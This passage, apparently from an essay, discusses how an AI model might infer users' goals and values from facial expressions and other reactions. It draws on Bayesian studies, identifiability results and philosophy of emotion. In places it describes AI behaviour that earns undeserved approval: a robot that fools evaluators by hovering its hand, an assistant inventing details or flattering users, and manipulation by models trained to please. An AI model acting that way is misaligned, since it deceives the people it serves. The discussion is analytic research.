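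The researchers got these probabilities by asking separate groups of people to reason forwards, for instance by rating how plausible a face would be if Grace wanted John to live and thought he was safe. They put these ratings into the formula and compared the results with the judgments of other participants, who reasoned backwards from the face. In the table, "recovered" means that participants preferred the desire or belief the researchers had in mind when they chose the face.

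| Experiment | Grace's role | Reactions shown | What participants recovered | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hears about the crash | To the news | Her desire, but her belief in only 2 of 8 conditions | 0.954 |
| 2a | Hears about the crash | Before and after the news | Both, in all 8 conditions | 0.953 |
| 2b | Hears about the crash | Before and after, with simpler expressions | Both, in 11 of 12 conditions | 0.950 |
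| 3 | Puts powder in the coffee | To the result | Both, if her action made sense; otherwise only her desire | 0.985 |
| 4 | Puts powder in the coffee | Before and after the result | Both, if her action made sense; otherwise usually not her belief | 0.950 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that people could recover Grace's desires throughout but needed more evidence to recover her beliefs. There were small exceptions. In one condition, Grace looked unhappy before the news and purely surprised after it. Participants couldn't tell whether she had wanted John to live or die, because a surprised face shows that something was unexpected but not whether it was welcome.

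Seeing Grace's face twice helped because a change from happy to unhappy suggests that she expected a different outcome. Surprise alone helped much less, even though people could see it in the pictures. For some outcomes, people thought Grace would look surprised whether or not she had expected the news, perhaps because a death is shocking even to someone who expected it.

In one condition of the powder story, Grace wants John to live but believes the powder is poison, puts it in his coffee anyway, and looks pleasantly surprised when he survives. Participants correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but wrongly inferred that she thought the powder was sugar, because her action would otherwise make no sense. Wu and colleagues warn that people may make similar mistakes about coercion, addiction and compulsion, where people knowingly act against their desires. An assistant could make the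 same mistake with a user who runs out of time and accepts a draft they dislike.

People do seem to use something like this model. When Wu and colleagues removed Grace's facial expressions from the model, its correlation with participants' judgments fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. They also tried a model that learned associations between features of the event, such as a smile or a death, and participants' answers. It reached a median correlation of 0.58 on conditions it had not seen, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

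But correlations of 0.95 or more mean that one group's conclusions about Grace's faces fitted other groups' expectations about how she would react, not that people were right about her 95% of the time. If both groups had the same mistaken ideas about emotions, the model would fit just as well, much as a similar model fitted observers' mistakes about the players on *Golden Balls*.

Participants also had far more help than an assistant would. They knew what Grace was reacting to, and that she had one of two desires and one of two beliefs. To choose between "wants John to live" and "wants John to die", they only needed to learn whether the news was good or bad for Grace, which is what a pleased or displeased face shows best. The user with the letter could want many different things, most of which would make the same face likely.

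### Applying Bayes' rule to the frown

Suppose the assistant considers four explanations for the frown. The user may want to keep the fishing trip, want an even shorter letter, want a faster reply, or be thinking about something unrelated, such as the trains to the funeral. Let $g$ be one of these goals, $o$ the event of the shortened letter appearing after half a minute, and $f$ the user's frustration. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after the frustration:

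$$P(g \mid f,o) = \frac{P(f \mid g,o) \, P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(f \mid g',o) \, P(g')}.$$

Here $P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed before the user reacted. The numbers below are made up for illustration. The last two columns may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| What the user wants | Probability before the reaction | Chance of frustration | Probability if the user is certainly frustrated | Probability if software reports frustration |
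|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the fishing trip | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| An even shorter letter | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| A faster reply | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Something unrelated | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

For the fishing trip, the calculation starts with $0.30 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The same step gives 0.18, 0.10 and 0.06 for the other goals, and the four results add up to 0.52. Dividing 0.18 by 0.52 gives about 0.35. So even if the assistant knew for certain that the user was frustrated, the probability that they wanted the fishing trip would rise only from 30% to 35%. The probability that they wanted a shorter letter would rise by the same amount. The frown therefore doesn't help the assistant choose between the two most likely goals, which call for opposite edits.

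The last column allows for mistakes in reading the face. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, point out that the models of Wu and colleagues and of de Melo and colleagues assume observers recognise emotions perfectly. When observers see only an expression $x$, they can instead add up the ways it could have come about:

$$P(g \mid x,o) \propto P(g) \sum_e P(x \mid e) \, P(e \mid g,o).$$

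The sum runs over every emotion $e$ the person may be feeling. In the table, the software detects 70% of real frustration but also reports frustration in 20% of cases where there is none. If the user wants the fishing trip, the chance that the software reports frustration is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The chances for the other goals are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35.

The software's mistakes in reading faces matter surprisingly little. A perfect detector would raise the probability of the right goal only from 33% to 35%, because the uncertainty comes mostly from frustration being similarly likely under each goal. Making the software better at recognising frowns would therefore hardly improve the assistant's editing of this letter.

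The result depends on the chances of frustration that the assistant assumes. If this user seldom minded long letters (a chance of 0.3 instead of 0.6 in the second row), being certain that the user was frustrated would make the fishing trip twice as likely as a shorter letter, at 42% to 21%. An assistant that knew the user well could therefore learn more from a frown than one meeting them for the first time. But if it wrongly believed that the user seldom minded long letters, its confidence would be unjustified.

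Adding goals to the list would also change the result. The user may have wanted the assistant to correct the spelling and leave the rest of the letter alone, but the table doesn't include that goal. The four probabilities would still add up to 1, leaving the missing goal at zero however often the user frowned. Ong and colleagues describe a related difficulty. To model how people infer the cause of an emotion, researchers first have to work out which possibilities people consider.

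Ong and colleagues add that a label such as "angry" leaves out what the anger is about. They say that current models of this type can't represent the difference between anger at a bad result and anger at the unfair process that led to it. If the assistant knew that the user was annoyed *at the missing sentence*, it would hardly need the calculation to infer the user's goal.

### Trying an edit or asking a question

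The assistant can learn more by doing something whose result depends on the user's goal. It could put the fishing trip back and see whether the user is pleased, or ask what is wrong. The next table starts from the case where the assistant is certain the user is frustrated, and its numbers are again illustrative.

| What the user wants | Probability after the frown | Chance of being pleased when the trip returns | Probability if pleased | Chance of saying that something was cut | Probability after that answer |
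|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the fishing trip | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| An even shorter letter | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A faster reply | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Something unrelated | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

A pleased reaction to the restored passage doubles the probability of the first goal to 69%. The user's pleasure is more informative than the original frown because restoring the passage would please someone who missed it but displease someone who wants a shorter letter. The assistant still can't be sure, because the user may be pleased about something else, such as a quicker reply or finding a convenient train.

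If the edit doesn't please the user, the probability of the first goal falls to 16%, and a shorter letter becomes the most likely goal at 48%. On these numbers, the edit pleases the user only 35% of the time. The assistant's best guess about the goal would be right 35% of the time before it restores the passage and, averaged over both possible reactions, 55% of the time afterwards.

Asking the user works better. If the user says something was missing, the probability of the first goal rises to 87%. Averaged over cases where the user does and doesn't say this, the assistant's best guess would be right 64% of the time. A real answer could raise this figure much further, since a user who wants a shorter letter will probably say so. Because questions interrupt people, the assistant could use the frown to decide when to ask and the answer to decide what to change.

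### When more reactions cannot help

Even many frowns may not show an assistant which goal is right. Suppose it produced ten similar drafts, all without the fishing trip and all too long for the card, and each independently frustrated the user. Using the chances in the first table, the assistant could nearly rule out a preference for faster replies (5%) and anything unrelated (less than 0.1%). But keeping the trip and shortening the letter would each have a probability of about 47%, so the assistant would be almost certain that one of the two was right but have no reason to prefer either.

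A goal is *identifiable* if the available observations could, in principle, single it out from its rivals. Beliefs make this harder, because a wrong goal combined with a suitable belief can predict the same reactions as the right one. Let $(g,b)$ and $(g',b')$ be two combinations of goal and belief, and let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be reactions to the outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$. If the reactions are independent once the goal, belief and outcomes are known, then

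$$\frac{P(g,b \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(g',b' \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \frac{P(g,b)}{P(g',b')} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_i \mid g,b,o_i)}{P(r_i \mid g',b',o_i)}.$$

If the two combinations predict the same reactions to every outcome, every fraction in the product is 1, so the odds stay the same however many reactions the observer collects.

Grace's face before the news shows how this can happen. If she looks happy, she may want John to live and believe he is on a safe flight, or want him dead and believe he was on the plane. Both explanations predict a happy face, so taking more photographs of her while she waits wouldn't show which is true. Participants could tell what she wanted only after learning whether John had survived and seeing her reaction.

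The letter raises a similar problem. Suppose the passage about the fishing trip also contains a joke, and every draft either keeps both or cuts both. Let $w_t$ be how much the user cares about the trip and $w_j$ how much they care about the joke. Even if the assistant can measure the user's satisfaction exactly, it will learn only the total, $w_t + w_j$, and not the two separate values. If the total is 2, the user may care only about the trip, only about the joke, or equally about both. They may even dislike the joke but put up with it for the sake of the trip ($w_t = 3$, $w_j = -1$). A single draft that keeps the trip and drops the joke would reveal $w_t$, and the assistant could subtract that from the total to find $w_j$.

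That inference would fail if the user skimmed the draft and thought the joke was still there. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies this problem for human feedback in general. It assumes that people judge what they *believe* the system has done. In one of its examples, evaluators watching a video rated a simulated robot highly because they thought its hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this mistake could conclude that the evaluators valued grasping, and avoid teaching the robot to hold its hand in front of balls.

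Lang and Forré model a person's feedback as the sum of the features the person believes are present, weighted by how much they like each one. They identify exactly which differences in what the person cares about would leave the feedback unchanged. No ambiguity remains if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person has at some point believed to be present. Here, the user has to believe at least once that either the trip or the joke is present without the other. The result assumes that the developer knows what the person believes and receives exact numerical ratings, neither of which a webcam can provide.

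An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang and others, 2024), shows that more data can't make up for a lack of variety. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the person, a system may not be able to tell which of several sets of preferences is right. Sometimes this ambiguity is harmless because all the sets would lead to the same behaviour. When they would lead to different behaviour, the system lacks information about what the person wants done.

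### Goals and rationality

Researchers faced the same problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a numerical description of those goals, that would explain what they did. Researchers usually assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from some random mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one can always choose a planner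 that turns it into the observed behaviour.

Three odd explanations fit any behaviour at all:

- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing, and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.

People reject such explanations without hesitation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine couldn't reject them by preferring simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they show that all three odd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include every bias and its strength. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in that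 account adds hardly any length, so a machine can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that biases are hard to measure. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for chocolate and wine. An observer can't tell from a high bid alone how much of it reflects a love of chocolate and how much reflects high digits. The proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one can always invent a language in which the right answer is short.

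Emotional reactions seem to offer a solution, because they show how people feel about a result and not just what they chose. Armstrong and Mindermann's own example makes this plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that almost nothing can beat. Bob is betting very confidently, but she stays in. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Her face when Bob shows his cards could reveal which goal she had, since she should be pleased to win if she wants the money and pleased to lose if she wants to flatter him.

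But this works only if Alice looks pleased when she gets what she wants. If she is trying to charm Bob, she will probably smile whoever wins. Expressions are also behaviour, so the proof applies to them as much as to bets. Any set of smiles and frowns is consistent with any goal, given the right assumption about how the person reacts. For example, a user who wants the fishing trip kept and reads each draft correctly reacts in the same way as one who wants it removed but always misreads whether it is there. We would reject the second explanation because we assume people read better than that, but both explanations fit the reactions equally well.

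Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A system can't learn these from observation alone. The chances of frustration in the worked example are partly assumptions of this kind. A developer might try to measure those chances by asking a thousand users what they wanted and recording how often they frowned. That would be sensible, but it assumes that people know what they want and report it honestly.

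People infer each other's goals all day, often agree about them, and are right often enough to rely on these inferences when they buy presents or run restaurants. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign of shared normative assumptions, and they hope researchers can find a small set of assumptions that would let a machine learn the rest from data. The assumptions needed for a letter of condolence are modest. Trouble is more likely when reasonable people disagree about what is a preference and what is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and even within one person.

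### What can break the tie

The most important assumption is that people tend to be pleased when they think they got what they wanted. It rules out the reversed explanations and fits the close link between joy and goal congruence. It has exceptions, though. Wu and colleagues note that, from a certain age, children expect someone who achieves a goal by doing wrong to feel remorse, not happiness. Similarly, a user who asked for a shorter letter to save time may feel guilty when they get it.

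It also helps to know what the person believes. An assistant can make those beliefs easier to predict by showing its changes clearly, with deleted sentences crossed out. A frown is then more likely to be about a change it really made. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest also observing people both before and after they see the result. A user who looks anxious as soon as they ask for a shorter letter, and relieved when the draft appears, was probably worried about losing something.

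Given assumptions like these, varied outcomes can reveal much about a person's goals. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if people always act optimally, observing them in a small number of different environments can be enough to remove all but trivial ambiguity, such as whether to measure satisfaction on a scale of 10 or of 100. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a similar result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for people whose choices are partly random in a known way. An observer can recover their reward function up to a constant by seeing them act either in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience, meaning how much weight they give to later rewards.

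These results hold only if the assumption about how people act is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions about the reward, and warns that no simple model is likely to capture the true relationship between preferences and behaviour. Varying the outcomes doesn't correct a false assumption. If the assistant assumes the user always reads drafts carefully, but the user sometimes skims, testing more drafts in those cases will only make it more confident in the wrong goal.

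A draft of the letter helps the assistant infer the user's goal if users with different likely goals would react to it differently. A longer draft with the fishing trip restored would please a user who missed the passage and annoy one who wants the letter to fit on the card. A draft that kept the trip and cut everything else would probably please both, so the assistant would learn very little about the user's goal from the reaction. That draft might still be the best one to send, because it would satisfy the user without the assistant having to find out which goal they had.

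To identify the user's goal, an assistant would have to choose the more informative draft even when another was more likely to please, and would sometimes have to show the user a letter it predicted they would dislike. A researcher can do this with volunteers in an experiment, but someone writing to a grieving friend will soon lose patience, and their frowns will then reflect annoyance at being tested rather than their opinion of the letter.

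## From a momentary goal to a value

If the assistant asks and the user confirms that they want the fishing trip back in the letter, the assistant can repair the letter. But it still can't tell whether the user wants the trip included because they just like the sentence or out of loyalty to friends, which is a value they would endorse on reflection.

### How values affect emotional reactions

Researchers have long assumed that people feel more strongly about things that bear on their values, but few had tested this directly. *From values to emotions* (Conte, Hahnel and Brosch, 2023) tested it in three experiments about nature. Participants first rated how much four principles, including protecting the environment and preventing pollution, guided their lives. Between two and twelve weeks later, they looked at 50 pictures. Some showed nature, such as a beautiful landscape or a polluted beach,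 and the rest showed other things, such as a city skyline or a dirty room.

Participants rated the intensity of their reaction to each picture. In the first experiment, electrodes on two fingers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. The table shows how much stronger the reactions were, in standard deviations, when concern for nature was one standard deviation higher.

| Participants | Measure | Pleasant pictures: nature / other | Unpleasant pictures: nature / other |
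|---|---|---|---|
| 116 students | Reported intensity | No reliable difference | 0.09 / −0.02 |
| 116 students (same group) | Skin conductance | 0.07 / −0.01 | No reliable difference |
| 211 students | Reported intensity | 0.05 / −0.02 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| 270 French adults | Reported intensity | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

People who cared more about nature generally reacted more strongly to pictures of it, but the effects were small and inconsistent. In the first experiment, concern for nature affected skin conductance only for pleasant pictures and reported intensity only for unpleasant ones. The rating scale, which ran from "very relaxing" to "very exciting", may partly explain these results, and the researchers replaced it in the later experiments. In the third experiment, concern for nature predicted reactions to dirty rooms and similar scenes just as well as reactions to polluted beaches,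 so being upset by a polluted beach did not indicate concern for nature in particular.

The second and third experiments also tested why values affect emotions. Participants rated how relevant each picture was to them, for instance whether it touched on their personal goals and concerns. In the second experiment, relevance accounted for 49% of the additional effect of values on reactions to unpleasant nature pictures, but it did not reliably account for the effect on reactions to pleasant ones. In the third, it accounted for 44% of the additional effect for pleasant nature pictures. The table's figures for these experiments hold relevance constant, so the full effect of values may be larger. The same people rated both relevance and intensity for each picture, which could make the two seem more closely connected than they are.

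Some evidence also comes from a brain-imaging study, described in *Appraising value* (Brosch and Sander, 2014), in which people could keep money or give it to charity. Those with more self-centred values gave less, and their brain regions involved in processing rewards responded more strongly when they could receive money themselves. Brosch and Sander ask whether values are just people's conscious picture of what they find rewarding, or whether believing that altruism is important can also move someone to act when no option is immediately rewarding. In the first case, a good measure of people's reactions would come close to measuring their values, but in the second it would miss some of what they hold important.

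### Why the inference is weaker in reverse

Even if a value reliably produced an emotion, the emotion might be poor evidence of the value, just as a scowl can be poor evidence of anger. Suppose that 20% of people count nature among their most important values, and that 90% of them are upset by a picture of a polluted beach. 60% of everyone else is upset too, because they find the rubbish disgusting or spend their holidays there. Learning that someone is upset would then raise the probability that nature is among their most important values from 20% to only 27%.

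Conte and colleagues measured a much weaker link than the one in this example. If the correlation between concern for nature and the strength of one reaction is 0.10, about what their largest figures imply, then someone who reacts more strongly than most people has about a 53% chance of caring about nature more than most people do. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many reactions from the same person would be more informative, especially if the observer compared reactions to nature with reactions to other things, since some people react strongly to everything.

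The researchers also had advantages that an assistant would lack. They studied one value and chose the pictures to suit it, while an assistant watching a user edit a letter would have to consider every value the letter might affect. And they asked people what they valued, which Conte and colleagues consider the most direct and effective way to measure values, since in Schwartz's theory people can report their values when asked, even if they rarely think about them.

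### Emotions as evaluations

Many philosophers connect emotions with values for a different reason. They think an emotion is itself an evaluation. As Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni explain in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, people who fear a snake, an exam or an uncle all evaluate what they fear as threatening. When people are angry, they evaluate something as offensive or obstructive.

Several philosophers, including Christine Tappolet, compare emotions to perceptions. Just as a coat can look scarlet, a remark can strike someone as offensive. On this view, the experience gives the person a reason to judge that the remark *is* offensive, unless a drug, a prejudice or something similar has distorted their reaction. The theory would also explain why someone who had never felt amusement would struggle to understand what "funny" means, much as a person born blind lacks part of what sighted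 people understand by "red".

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think emotions are attitudes instead. On their view, someone who fears a snake is taking a stance towards it, which is different from perceiving that it is dangerous. This fits the way people ask each other to justify emotions. If Marie says she knows there is a car outside because she saw it, nobody asks her to justify seeing it. But if she calls an action unfair because it made her indignant, people naturally ask why she was indignant. She might reply that she saw someone being humiliated, or that she cares about social justice.

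Both theories support treating an annoyed frown as the user's evaluation of the edit. But the philosophers mostly use "values" to mean features of the thing being evaluated, such as the unfairness of an action, rather than a person's commitments, such as Marie's commitment to social justice. Marie could notice that an action is unfair without being committed to social justice.

### Emotions that people reject

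An emotion sometimes persists even though the person's judgement conflicts with the evaluation it contains. *The significance of recalcitrant emotion* (D'Arms and Jacobson, 2003) calls such emotions *recalcitrant*. For example, a passenger may be terrified of a flight they believe is safe. *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions* (Grzankowski) describes someone who wakes up angry with their partner over something the partner did in a dream.

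Such cases are a problem for the comparison with perception. A stick standing in water looks bent even to people who know it is straight, and seeing it that way isn't irrational. But Grzankowski argues that someone who judges a dog to be harmless *shouldn't* be afraid of it, and perceptual theories have trouble explaining why. According to iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions*, the philosopher Michael Brady also thinks the challenge raised by recalcitrant emotions is to explain this conflict.

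An AI system has to allow for this conflict, though it doesn't have to solve the puzzle. A camera in the cabin would record the passenger's fear but not the belief that the flight is safe. Asking the passenger may not always help either, because people can have such a conflict without noticing it, as Grzankowski points out.

The passenger's fear is still evidence that they want to live, a desire they would certainly endorse on reflection. They reject only the idea that the flight endangers their life. A system would therefore be wrong to conclude that the passenger opposes flying. It could correctly conclude that they want to stay alive, but it could have assumed that without observing their reaction.

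Moods, tiredness and habit cause a different problem, because people may act on them without considering whether they endorse the result. Deonna and colleagues describe someone who is angry with their boss, remembers a funny joke, and then becomes irritated with the boss again. They ask whether the person was angry with the boss all along or was just in an irritable mood that was repeatedly directed at the boss.

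A user's goal can be real without reflecting a value. A tired user may sincerely want a letter to be three lines long so that they can go to bed, then be ashamed of it the next morning. Another user may insist on ending every letter with "Yours faithfully" because a teacher once told them to. They would be annoyed if the assistant changed the ending, but might not care once they thought about it.

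### Values that rarely cause a reaction

People can also hold a value for years without showing much emotion about it if nothing threatens or supports it. Someone who has always been free to vote may rarely feel anything about voting rights, but would be furious to lose them.

An assistant could easily underestimate values it has never violated. If it has never revealed a user's secrets, for example, it has never seen how the user reacts to a breach of privacy. If it ranked values by how often they provoked emotion, it would put privacy near the bottom because it had respected the user's privacy.

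Users also can't react to harm they don't notice. Suppose the assistant invents a touching detail about the fishing trip for the condolence letter, and the user assumes they mentioned it. They may smile at the new version even if honesty is one of their most important values.

Values may also affect which emotions people *want* to feel. *Desired Emotions Across Cultures* (Tamir et al., 2016) studied this in 2,328 participants across eight samples from different regions of the world.

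| Values the person endorsed | Emotions they wanted more of |
|---|---|
| Concern for others, such as benevolence | Empathy and compassion |
| Self-interest, such as power | Anger and pride |
| Openness to change, such as self-direction | Interest and excitement |
| Conservation, such as tradition | Calmness, and less fear |

These patterns did not depend on differences in the emotions people felt. So values are linked partly to the emotions people want to feel, which a webcam can't record. Two users may look equally angry about a bad edit to a letter, although one thinks anger is the right response and the other is trying to calm down. If the second user does calm down, their face will show less anger, but they may care just as much about the letter. De Leersnyder and colleagues found that anger is more common when self-focused values are at stake, but an observer who relies on this could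 misjudge people who try not to get angry.

### Caring about something without endorsing it

Momentary goals and emotions that conflict with a person's own judgment are easier to interpret if we separate what the person cares about from what they endorse. An emotion is better evidence of what they care about, because a concern can affect people even if they don't approve of it. Some cases are harder to judge than that of the fearful passenger.

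Suppose the assistant points out that the user has misspelled the name of the person who died, and the user gets angry. They probably don't want to look careless, and the mistake may hurt more because they care deeply about getting the name right. On reflection, almost anyone would rather have the correction, so a system that stopped correcting names because of the anger would be acting against the user's values. But the user might also be angry because the assistant was condescending, and they might stand by that complaint later. Their anger alone doesn't show whether they object to the correction or to its tone.

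Flattery causes the opposite problem. If the assistant calls the letter the most moving it has ever read, the user may be delighted. The delight shows that they care about writing well or being a good friend, but not that they value flattery, because it probably depends on believing the compliment. One test is whether they would still be pleased after learning that the assistant said the same to everyone. A few people might be, but most would feel foolish.

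*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about AI conversations in general. A satisfied user may have got what they wanted, or the system may have subtly manipulated them, and there is no clear way to tell which. The risk is greater with models trained to please their users.

Addiction can make people want something intensely while wishing they didn't. Someone who is trying to give up gambling might ask an assistant for tonight's football odds and be thrilled to see them. The thrill and the goal of placing a bet are both real, but the gambler may hate having that goal. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who wants to be free of the craving with one who doesn't care either way. Two gamblers who differed in this way might look equally excited by the odds.

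Edelman and colleagues argue that a person's choices combine their values with addiction, impulse and social pressure, and that a ranking of preferences can't separate them. Someone who puts their career before their relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under influences such as addiction, or by asking what people would prefer if they had full information. But Edelman and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which influences to exclude and how much information is enough. A gambler may endorse their bets on Friday night and regret them on Monday morning. Most people would trust the Monday judgement, but they would be relying on their own view of what counts as clear thinking.

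In the last case, a user asks for a story about a wedding and is disgusted to find that the couple are two men. This user may have grown up with a prejudice and rejected it since, but still feel disgust. The disgust is then recalcitrant, and the user would be dismayed if the assistant treated it as one of their values. Another user may stand by the disgust and explain that it comes from their respect for tradition. By the definition used here, the second user is expressing a value, and the disgust was a fairly good clue to it.

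Endorsement therefore helps to show whether a value is the person's own, but not whether it is good. The perceptual theory doesn't settle the second question either. Under that theory, people can trust their emotions unless something has distorted them, but a bigot won't regard their own prejudice as a distortion. Even if the assistant inferred a user's values perfectly, its developers would still have to decide which stories it should write.

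A person's considered judgement isn't always a better guide to their values than their emotions, either. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes it is a sin to help Jim escape from slavery. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, but then remembers Jim's kindness and tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it. An observer who trusted only the judgements Huck endorsed would have sent the letter, even though Huck's affection for Jim expresses what he cares about better than the principles he has learned, and is also morally better.

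### Starting with an emotion and asking about the value

A middle position between inferring values from emotions and ignoring emotions is to treat an emotion as a sign that something important may be at stake, which the person can then identify and put into words. Human Systems, a design course that draws on Joe Edelman's work, developed an exercise for doing this. Human Systems' *Emotions, Values, and Wisdom* bases the exercise on the idea that every feeling reminds us of something important to us.

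Human Systems' *Emotions to Values Worksheet* asks people to recall a situation in which they felt an uncomfortable emotion and write down what caused it, such as "I felt frustrated because people were late". It advises beginners to avoid emotions related to past trauma. People then look for outside pressures on their behaviour. For example, they may have been trying to fit in, show others how to behave, or achieve some practical result.

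Values-Based Data Science & Design describes the last step in full. People look for a way of acting that these pressures crowded out. They can think of somebody who would have handled the situation well, consider what advice they would give themselves, or ask what would have seemed worthwhile if they had ignored the pressures. Then they write a phrase that describes the value.

Someone frustrated by latecomers might start the exercise thinking that they value punctuality. They might then realise that they wanted the meeting to end on time to impress their manager, and that they missed having a relaxed conversation before it began. Another person, whose frustration could have looked identical, might do the same exercise and conclude that they do value punctuality, as a form of respect.

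The exercise gives the person the final say, which avoids many of the mistakes an observer could make. But its starting point is too strong, because not every emotion is a reminder of something important. A passenger's fear or a gambler's craving may be one, but a bad mood at breakfast may just come from a bad night's sleep. The exercise also treats fitting in and achieving results as pressures to set aside, although conformity and achievement are two of Schwartz's ten basic values. Someone who sincerely values achievement might therefore reach an answer that is more attractive but less accurate.

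The worksheet also suggests checking the final phrase by looking for a "deeply relaxing yes" in the body. This uses a second emotional reaction to test what the first one meant. The second reaction may be more reliable, since the person is calm and has thought about the question. But people can also feel relaxed because the phrase flatters them. A bigot, for example, may feel at ease with "respect for tradition".

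Edelman later worked with Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe on a way for AI systems to ask people about their values. Their 2024 paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, defines values as "not merely instrumental" criteria that people use in making choices. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you need one that is open, but you may also want one where the two of you can talk intimately, and only this second criterion reflects a value.

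Their method starts from a difficult choice rather than an emotion. They asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should consider when answering one of three questions, such as how a Christian girl considering an abortion should decide. A chatbot then interviewed each participant. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card", which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

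The cards describe what a person pays attention to, because a single word like "honesty" can cover several values. One card describes matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, another choosing words that others won't misunderstand, and a third speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. A user who frowned at an exaggerated sentence could have had any of these in mind.

Participants took a median of 15 minutes, 97% ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. These results show that an AI system can help people state values they recognise as their own. But Klingefjord and colleagues didn't test whether people's later choices matched their cards, so it's unclear whether the cards were accurate. Participants were also considering how a chatbot should advise a stranger, which may bring out different values from those they live by.

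Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants to judge each other's values. Participants read stories written by a language model about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. This adds a check beyond the bigot's own endorsement. But a majority can share a prejudice, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories.

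As with goals, an assistant could use a strong reaction to decide when to ask about values. Reactions could also help it notice when a stated value seems incomplete. If a user says they want honest criticism but gets angry every time they receive it, the assistant has good reason to raise the subject. But it shouldn't assume that the anger reveals the user's real values. The user may want honest criticism precisely because they find it hard to take.

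Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long exchange with an AI system, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. A user who hears "It sounds as if you value loyalty" may agree because it is flattering. The assistant would do better to ask why the fishing trip matters and wait for the user's answer before suggesting one.

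## AI systems that have learned from users' reactions

Several research groups have built systems that learn from people's faces, gaze or mouse movements, and some of them work. But the researchers usually knew in advance what counted as doing well, so their systems didn't have to infer what the person wanted.

### Facial feedback in a video game

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues asked visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train an AI player in a version of Super Mario. Trainers pressed one key if they approved of what Mario had just done and another if they disapproved. The system learned to predict these judgements and chose the actions with the best predicted response. The visitors gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later, as people had in earlier studies of this method. A system that could detect approval from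 facial expressions might keep learning after its trainer got tired of pressing keys.

The study had 561 participants aged 6 to 72, of whom 498 provided usable data. The researchers told some of them that their faces would help train Mario, with happy expressions counting as approval and sad ones as disapproval. In fact, Mario learned only from the keys. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard that compared their Mario with those of relatives or friends in the same room. The four groups therefore had the instruction about faces, the leaderboard, both or neither.

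Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether the trainer had approved or disapproved, using two seconds of video around each keypress. Its accuracy on people who were not in its training data ranged from 62% to 79%. Always guessing "approve" would have been right about 52% of the time. The network did worst in the group with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, and best in the group with both.

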